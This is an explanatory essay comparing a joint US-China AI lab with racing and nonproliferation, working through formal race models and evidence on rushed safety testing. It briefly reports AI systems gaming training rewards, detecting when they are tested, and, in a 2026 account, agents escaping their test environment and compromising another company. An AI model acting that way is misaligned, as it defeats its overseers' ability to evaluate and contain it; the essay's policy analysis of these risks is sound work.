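# Can a Joint AI Project Be Both Safer and Faster Than a Race or a Nonproliferation Agreement?

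## What is being compared, and what do "safer" and "faster" mean?

A joint AI project is a single development effort that former rivals fund, staff and govern together. The rivals could be companies, but the best-known recent proposals involve the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. Supporters see such a project as a way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) without the dangers of a race to build it first. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might follow soon after, since AGI systems could do AI research.

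The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib make the claim most clearly in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), where they rule out the alternatives. They argue that racing is too dangerous, because the country that comes second could face a rival with unassailable military power, and a country that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack before the gap widens. They also argue that disarmament would sacrifice too much. When the United States and Russia agreed to cut their nuclear launchers, each could spend the savings on something more useful, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the cures, inventions and wealth it would bring.

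The proposal relies on software being easy to copy. If the leader hands over its model, the laggard catches up at once and there is nothing left to race for. But a promise to share would not be credible on its own, because either side could hide a better model. The proposal therefore calls for the two countries to merge leading labs into one and make it the best in the world. As long as it stays the best, each government knows that access to the lab's models puts it at the frontier.

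Goldstein and Salib expect this lab to be safer because neither country would fear that caution might lose it the race. They expect it to move quickly because researchers from both sides would exchange ideas and both governments would supply money and compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. They say both countries would enjoy the advantages of AI "without losing momentum". But that passage compares the lab with disarmament, and any working lab would make faster progress than no lab. Moving faster than a race would be much harder. To support that claim, they cite the pooled talent, money and ideas, and give Silicon Valley house parties as an example of how ideas travel, but they don't estimate how much any of this would add.

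*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), published a month earlier by the same two writers, compares the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. This is a good argument against a race between equals, but it has no bearing on the joint lab's speed, because the runners would stop running while the lab would keep developing AI.

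The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected nearly the opposite. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the discussion of collaboration in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists the benefits he saw in averting a race: more safety, slower AI progress, less damage from conflict, more sharing of ideas about safety, and a fairer distribution of the results. Slower progress is a benefit because it allows more considered responses. Bostrom also thought that an international project might deserve security tight enough to cut it off almost completely from the outside world.

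In a later revision of *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Brian Tomasik (2013) pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Rivals who keep their insights about controlling AI to themselves also keep back their insights about building it. Secrecy therefore makes a race slower as well as less safe, and Tomasik could not tell which effect matters more. A merger also has opposing effects on speed, because it removes a reason to hurry but pools what the rivals know. Bostrom counted the first effect, while Goldstein and Salib count the second. The *pooling gain* measures this second effect as the research output of the joint project divided by the output of the leading developer in a race. It could be well above one, or below one if committees and compromises reduce output by more than the extra people add.

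Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in the same guide, thought much of Bostrom's plan depends on low "recalcitrance", the book's word for how hard it is to improve AI further. A secretive international effort may make sense if powerful AI arrives suddenly, but much less so if it takes long, incremental work. Brundage also questioned whether safety and capability conflict. Developers may care about safety, customers may pay for it, and AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. Where that is true, a race sacrifices less safety than Bostrom feared, so merging projects would improve safety less. Brundage added that "AI" is too broad a category for this kind of strategy, since the urgency of collaboration depends on what sort of system developers are building. Progress since then looks more incremental than sudden, though AI's growing part in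 its own development could still change that.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that AI coding agents had a crucial role in AI engineering by October 2026. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts had given AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived. Controlling AI had also become a practical problem. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) records that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind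 and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The Trump administration objected that the United States could not pause because China would not. But it had already shown that it could stop a model. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks.

### Race, nonproliferation and joint project

In a race, rival developers or states each try to reach advanced AI first. The standard worry, given by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), is that every team has an incentive to finish first by skimping on safety if need be. *Haste risk* is the added chance of catastrophe from cutting safety work to go faster. Racing is also a doctrine, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call "AGI Racing" in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). It holds that powerful nations serve their own interest by speeding up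 to get AGI before competitors do. They reject it and argue that cooperation would deliver most of the promised benefits at much smaller risk.

The United States and China may not be racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China. If China is not racing, a comparison that assumes a two-country race makes every alternative look better than it is. Competition among American companies is harder to dismiss. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, acknowledging that no single lab can ease off without falling behind, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

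The second pathway is a nonproliferation equilibrium, a stable state in which rivals refrain from building AI beyond some limit because each expects the others to refrain or be stopped. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by departing alone. A signed treaty is an equilibrium only if no party can gain from *breakout*, which means leaving or cheating on the agreement in order to race ahead. That normally takes *verification*, some means of checking that the others are keeping their word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a draft agreement under which states would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. A milder version is *pacing*,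 which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping.

The term "nonproliferation", borrowed from nuclear policy, fits AI imperfectly. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), object that the nuclear framing inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The nuclear treaty also bars states without the bomb from acquiring it while letting five powers keep theirs, whereas the limit discussed here binds the front-runners as well. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, distinguish a nonproliferation regime with norms of use from verified caps on development, and both from an "International Monopoly", in which one organisation controls the cutting edge.

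A joint project need not be a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib would let other labs continue, provided the joint lab stays ahead of them. That would be hard, because outsiders may gain on a lab that spends heavily on safety. The joint lab could then speed up, which would bring back the race, or the two governments could restrain the outsiders, which would amount to nonproliferation for everyone except the joint project. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect that any eventual regime may combine elements of several types. They think a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than verified caps, though it might reduce national sovereignty. So the practical choice may be whether a ban should exempt a joint project.

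A national crash programme does not count as a joint project, even if allies take part, because it would still be competing in the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes the American choice as one between a unilateral US-led project and a control regime that includes China.

### Four kinds of "faster"

"Faster" may refer to the date when somebody first builds AGI, the date when people can use it safely, the date when its benefits reach most people, or the pace of change during the most dangerous stretch of development. A project can be faster by one of these measures and slower by another. Suppose a race would produce AGI in 2030 with three years of safety work left, while a joint project would produce it in 2031 with one year left. The race would reach AGI a year earlier, but AGI that is safe to use a year later. The racers might also use their AGI before finishing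 the safety work.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) builds this distinction into a model. Launch comes at time *T* = *T*<sub>agi</sub> + *T*<sub>pause</sub>, where *T*<sub>agi</sub> is the time until AGI is technically ready to deploy and *T*<sub>pause</sub> is any deliberate delay after that. Bostrom assumes that safety research benefits greatly from having the real system to study, with weeks to months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at the ordinary rate, and very slow progress after that. On those assumptions, a month of waiting just after AGI exists adds more safety than a month before, and over a wide range of settings the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. Speeding up development before AGI can also be worthwhile. In one case, with AGI five years away by default, the best launch date is only 1.3 years from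 the start. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", a noticeable shift from the 2014 list. However, the phases are his guesses, and the advice depends on their accuracy.

A joint project might help by allowing a longer pause. A developer in a race can wait only while its *lead* over the next developer lasts, and Bostrom puts present leads at a few months. A joint project with nobody close behind could take longer over its checks, though it could also take far too long. Bostrom worries that an international body with broad discretion over timing might put off the launch repeatedly, for reasons that seem good each time.

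When most people benefit from AGI depends on much more than when a laboratory builds it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. But he expected it to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, because the technology takes time to spread. Bostrom adds that new medicines must still go through long clinical trials. If a joint project reached AGI six months early and then spent a year arguing over access, most people would not benefit any sooner.

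The case for speed mostly rests on the life expectancy of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that aligned superintelligence could raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch still lengthens the average life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold is this high because the calculation counts only people now alive and compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom's models allow for waiting, and safety improves in the meantime, a delay often gives the better result. Giving weight to future generations would make extinction count as a far greater loss. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes on catastrophic risk, calls the push for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

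Faster may be worse when it means moving more quickly through the dangerous stretch. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which are better still at building the next, capabilities could grow far more quickly than anyone can test them. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI says it expects that acceleration may one day be so high that the world will need to pace it. Bostrom points out that if model development stops while chips and algorithms keep improving, capabilities could jump suddenly when it restarts. An agreement might then delay AGI by years and still leave people less time to react when it comes.

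### Safer against what?

Most of this literature focuses on the danger of losing control of AI systems. Alignment means making these systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and Rendall and colleagues describe why this is hard. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Even when a system behaves as intended, developers largely cannot see why, so it may act differently outside training. Frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could do enormous harm, even without hostility, by taking resources that people need. A developer's ability to address these problems depends partly on its *safety share*, the fraction of its research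 effort that it devotes to making its systems safe. A joint project removes one reason to keep that share low, but does not by itself make the research succeed.

War would be a danger even if alignment were easy. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may strike first. AI also makes the balance of power hard to judge, since nobody can count capabilities the way they count missiles, and two governments might each go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that war would follow. Superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to many policymakers, and it is hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless computing project. If the danger comes from fear of falling behind, shared access to the same models would address that fear directly, and so would a limit that both sides trusted.

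Misuse means that malicious people use a working system to cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a small drug company whose researchers set an AI system to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX. Merging two laboratories does little to prevent misuse, which depends on who can use the resulting models and under what safeguards. A joint project that released its models widely could create a greater risk of misuse than a competitor in a race that kept its models secret.

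Another danger is seizure of power, in which a government, a faction or a few insiders use advanced AI to put themselves beyond anyone's control. Rendall and colleagues raise this as an objection to an American monopoly, which could empower dictators at home. In a joint project, two governments watch each other, which gives some protection, but the project also concentrates the most capable systems and much of the world's compute in one place. Rendall and colleagues also list being overtaken by a rival among the dangers of a race. This may be the worst outcome of all for the country overtaken without being a catastrophe for the rest of the world. A government that asks whether a joint project is "safer" may well mean safer for itself, and it could reject a project that lowers the danger to humanity because it would rather keep its chance of winning.

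## Does a race make AI development more dangerous?

A joint project can remove haste risk only if a race creates it. Much of the later work on whether a race does builds on the model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013, which is short enough to work through in full.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI matters. It works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

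A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal, so whoever skimps most on safety wins, but when μ is large, skimping rarely changes the result.

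Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, which depends on what the teams know.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that exceeds 1.

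If each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team always wins, and a strong team is more cautious than a weak one. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/*k*, again up to a maximum of 1, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1.

If every team knows every team's capability, the only capability difference that matters is the gap Δ between the top two. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its chance of a successful AI would fall to the same level. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is at least *e*. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks below *e*, and almost none when it is barely ahead.

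The chance of disaster is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The last two columns below take μ = 2 and *e* = 1. With these values, the teams are bitter enemies, but the strongest possible team's advantage over the weakest is twice what any team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ < *en*; otherwise 0 | 0% | 60% |
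| Only its own | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if μ < *k*; otherwise *k*<sup>*n*</sup>/((*n* + 1)μ<sup>*n*</sup>) | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ < *e*; otherwise add (μ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ<sup>*n*</sup>) to this | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. A team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by taking risks, and a leader with four rivals is likely to have one of them close behind. In this example, the average gap between the top two teams falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

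Extra teams can, however, make the race slightly safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### One team, and no calendar

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, to reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. If all the teams merge into one, the risk falls to zero, because a lone team gains nothing by cutting safety and so chooses *s* = 1. Putting *n* = 1 into the formulas, which apply only when there is a rival to beat, gives a different answer.

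This result is weaker than it looks, because the model assumes that a team can always make its AI completely safe by giving up some speed. A real project might take every precaution anyone can think of and still lose control of its AI. The merger must also include every team. If four of five teams merge, the fifth is still a rival, and the risk falls at best to the level of a two-team race, unless the merger gives the new team such a large lead that it can ignore the fifth. When capabilities are public, that lead must be at least *e*.

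The model also ranks the teams without giving their finishing dates, so it cannot settle whether one merged team would be faster than several racing ones. If we read the score as a speed, the merged team is at a disadvantage because it chooses full safety and scores *c* − 1, while a racing winner scores *c* − *s*. To match the winner, the merged team would need a capability at least 1 − *s* higher. Pooled talent and compute might supply that much, but the model cannot show whether they would.

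Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race in calendar time. Three labs start when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much compute each puts into capability research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Most of this improvement comes from the extra time. If every lab has to spend a quarter of its compute on safety but the race continues, the risk falls only to 54%.

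The figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose to race that hard. When Gan removes only the contest for first place, over 90% of the difference in risk disappears, or 69% if full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead. The labs also slow to the coordinated pace if each publishes its findings immediately, because none can get ahead. Goldstein and Salib's joint lab relies on much the same effect, but in Gan's model ending the contest reduces risk by slowing development.

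Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point without the mathematics. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, so they learn less about safety at every level of capability. A race could therefore be dangerous even if developers never reduced their safety share. They also report the standard reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work, so slower AI progress also slows safety progress. That reply weakens the case for delay in general, but it isn't a reason to give researchers less time with each system once it exists.

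### Does it help to know how far ahead the rivals are?

In the two-team example, the risk rises from zero when teams know nobody's capability to 42% when they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information makes a race more dangerous, and the result would be awkward for any agreement that relies on verification, since inspectors reveal what each side can do. But the result depends on the values of μ and *e*. If we halve both, the risk when teams know only their own capability rises to 56% for two teams and 72% for five, while the other two rows stay the same, so public information becomes safer than private information.

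Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that public information is usually safer than private information. They keep two states and the same trade-off, but drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their version state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) / (exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*mk*<sub>2</sub>)),

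where *k* is a state's score and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into Armstrong's.

States feel less pressure to cut safety when they learn that there is a wide gap between them, but they cut it sharply when they learn that they are level. In a very decisive race, a slight gain in speed settles a contest between equals, so the harm from discovering equality can outweigh the benefit of discovering a gap. In less decisive races, cutting corners gains little, and openness improves safety. The switch happens at *m* = 6 in the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but governments can hardly choose to be ignorant of their own capabilities.

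In their historical examples, the United States sped up both when it overestimated its rival and when it learned that the contest was close. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The launch of Sputnik revealed a close contest in space and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had been content to leave alone. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. It's also unclear how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is an iteration of an existing one, which fairly describes how developers now build each new AI model.

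In another version of their model, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then has less control over the total risk, so it invests less in safety. AI seems closer to this version than to Armstrong's model, where only the winner can do harm. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment did so when no one had won the race.

### When unsafe developers move faster

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, take a different approach. Their developers do not calculate an equilibrium. They run many races and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Some always work safely, some never do, and some start safely and then repeat their opponent's last move. A safe developer needs *W* rounds to reach the goal. An unsafe one moves at speed *s* > 1 and needs only *W*/*s* rounds, though it runs a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings. (Here *s* stands for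 speed, not safety.)

Suppose a race's goal is near and the final prize is much larger than anything developers earn along the way. If all developers are unsafe, they collect the prize *s* times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − *p*. They would all do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so safe behaviour spreads only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

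With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers cut corners and are better off for it. Above 78%, they are careful even without regulation, because carelessness is too likely to ruin them. (Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.) Between the thresholds, unsafe development takes over, even though everyone would be better off if all developed safely. In Han and colleagues' model, regulation is needed only in this middle range.

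The lower threshold is much too high for catastrophes like these. It is based only on the developers' winnings, and no sensible government would accept a 30% chance of human extinction to get AI in two-thirds of the time. Han and colleagues found the same zones when a setback hits everyone in the race, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill are not in the race. The upper threshold is an alarming prediction that developers would keep cutting corners even if this gave them a three-in-four chance of ruin.

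If the goal is distant, income earned during the race matters more than the prize, and safe strategies come to dominate when the risk of a setback is 60%. Han and colleagues even recommend that regulators encourage risk-taking in some long races. How much a race endangers safety therefore depends partly on how close developers think they are to the goal. Whether the goal is near or distant, the safe route is slower, taking 50% longer at *s* = 1.5.

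People don't always respond to risk as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more. Each unsafe move raised a player's own risk of losing out at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that cautious people would play more safely in general, but the data supported neither prediction.

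Instead, players tended to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and those who fell behind took more risks than those who were ahead. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and their 338 participants were not running AI companies. But it fits the idea that having a rival encourages recklessness, and it gives some reason to doubt that developers will become careful just because the danger is great.

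### What haste does to quality

The best evidence from real research comes from biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The field suits the question because each structure is a separate project, and the archive scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each project would attract, using facts known before it began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this predicted number the project's potential.

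They then compared protein projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 60% more likely to end up in a race between teams. Scientists finished them about two and a half months (11%) sooner, but the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why the structures of important proteins were worse. When Hill and Stein controlled for size and complexity, the effect on quality shrank by only about 10%. They also compared projects run by the same scientist and found a similar drop in quality, though the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. Their most useful comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover a wide range of proteins and care less about publishing first. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker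 for these groups, but it should have been just as strong if difficulty were the cause. In a separate survey experiment, researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when Hill and Stein described a project as highly competitive.

Other scientists eventually repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Racing therefore produced a first answer sooner, but a good answer often required a second experiment. Relying on second attempts would be a terrible way to build superintelligence, because a serious mistake might leave nobody to make one. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI, though, because AI developers, unlike biologists, might endanger themselves by rushing.

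Evidence from AI companies is more direct but much less systematic. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which draws on the same report, states that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but more recently sometimes had less than a week. OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI at the time. Better testing tools could explain some of the reduction, but one tester called it reckless.

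In 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that testing had to go as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a New York Times investigation. OpenAI's agents escaped months later.

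David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned and wrote that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* also reports OpenAI's response that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

These reports all concern one company, and none has a comparison group like Hill and Stein's. A monopolist with investors to satisfy might also set tight release dates. Still, the reports describe the behaviour the models predict, and in the 2026 case a serious failure followed.

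### The risk of war

A race between states might also provoke an attack on the leader, whatever its effect on safety testing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption, shared by advocates of racing, that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. If so, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it. A nuclear power relies on its ability to retaliate, so a superintelligence that could disable its missiles would leave it defenceless. A nuclear-armed rival might therefore strike the leader's data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping the conflict would stay limited.

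Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the leader to avoid this danger, none of them attractive. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would not need to race either. The leader might conceal its progress, but it would have to hide huge flows of energy, chips and researchers from a capable intelligence service. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but it would expect that only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

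In Armstrong's model, a large lead makes the winner careful. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a large lead, if rivals can see it, prompts them to attack the leader. With a narrow lead, an attack is less likely but the winner is less careful. If both arguments are right, no lead is safe, which is a better reason to end a race than either argument provides alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could destabilize nuclear deterrence even if nobody launches a preventive war. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. AI could help one side find the other's submarines and missiles, and even the suspicion that it had done so would put forces on hair-trigger alert. Faster military decisions would also leave less time for leaders to call each other. Advances in AI might cause all of these problems without a race, but a race would leave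 less time to negotiate solutions.

A state may race even if it knows that racing is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. But they argue that this government would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, so it will hold back if it trusts the other side to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table of payoffs, the dangers they describe lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1, but racing alone is still worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. To show that racing is against a country's interest, they also need their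 claims that victory may not bring domination and that racing provokes the other side to race.

AI may not give any country a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still start a war. The history of arms races is inconclusive. According to a review by Emery-Xu and colleagues, one study found that most arms races are associated with a higher probability of conflict, but that nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals are not. A contest between the United States and China might well be one of those exceptions. The risk of war seems real, but it depends on several beliefs that governments may not hold, whereas a release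 date is enough to create pressure to cut testing.

### When competition rewards safety

In Armstrong's model, safety is purely a handicap, but in most industries it is also a selling point. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that customers who can judge a product's safety will pay less for a dangerous one or buy from somebody else. A company that releases dangerous products also damages its reputation and may face lawsuits and stricter regulation. A firm that expects to stay in business for a long time has good reason to avoid these consequences. Under these conditions, competition improves safety because dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival.

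Being first may also be worth less than it is in the racing models. Latecomers can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, and they know more about the market and the rules. Askell and colleagues concede that if AI offers little first-mover advantage, companies have less reason to skimp on safety. Companies may also compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as they do in other technologies, instead of racing to a finishing line. A firm with a comfortable lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

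Even so, Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker in AI than elsewhere. Buyers can't inspect a neural network, and its developers struggle to explain its decisions. When they wrote, it was also unclear who would be liable when an autonomous system harms the public. A company also has too little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. They compare this with a faulty car brake, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car.

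Market pressure works best against failures that are frequent, visible and small enough for the company to survive. If a chatbot gives bad advice or leaks private data, customers notice, and a competitor can win them over. Loss of control, however, could happen during training or testing, before there is a product to judge, and no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the company and everyone else. Merging all the leading developers would therefore remove little market protection against the largest risks, but it could make ordinary products less safe because customers would have no other supplier. A joint project might still preserve some rivalry between its teams.

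## Can rivals hold back without merging, and how much would it slow AI?

Rivals could stop rushing without merging. They could keep their own laboratories and agree to go slower, or slow down without an agreement because each expects the others to do the same. If that works, a joint project isn't the only way to remove haste risk, and it would need some other advantage over these simpler arrangements, such as speed.

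### Two firms and a safety threshold

The economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would voluntarily slow down. In their model, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so a year of racing adds one unit. The safety threshold is the most capable AI that people know how to handle. It rises at a constant rate *g*, which is less than 1, so firms that keep racing eventually exceed it.

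There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a yearly chance of disaster that may grow the further it goes. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, no matter whose system caused it. Pausing doesn't end the hazard at once, because the dangerous system still exists and safety has to catch up with it. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

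The firms can both race forever, or they can pace, which here means that both advance at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold. Suppose that *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.06. Profits then grow by 6% a year if both firms race and by 3% if both pace. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ and the firms discount future profits at rate *r*, each dollar of current annual profit is worth

- 1/(*r* − 0.06 + λ) if both race, and
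- 1/(*r* − 0.03) if both pace.

Once λ exceeds 3% a year, the firms earn more if both pace than if both race. But a firm might earn still more by racing while its rival paces, and Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium cutoffs account for that temptation. The example below also assumes that α = 0.10 and β = 0.04.

| Hazard | In the example | Which is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Under 3% a year | Only racing |
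| Between the two cutoffs | 3% to 5% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Over 5% a year | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is also 3%. A firm that races from a level start sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same hazard as if both were racing, and it earns at least as much because its rival is no further ahead. It can therefore secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, and it will race if pacing is worth less. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth while its rival keeps racing.

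Between the cutoffs, the result depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. Slowing down is the better choice if the rival will pace too, but it just gives away the lead if the rival is determined to race. Public calls for pacing, like those company leaders made in September 2026, could matter a good deal in this range but would achieve nothing below it.

A hazard of 3% a year adds up to a 26% chance of disaster over ten years, and the firms in this example would race at any lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh point out that these firms count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would start pacing at a lower hazard.

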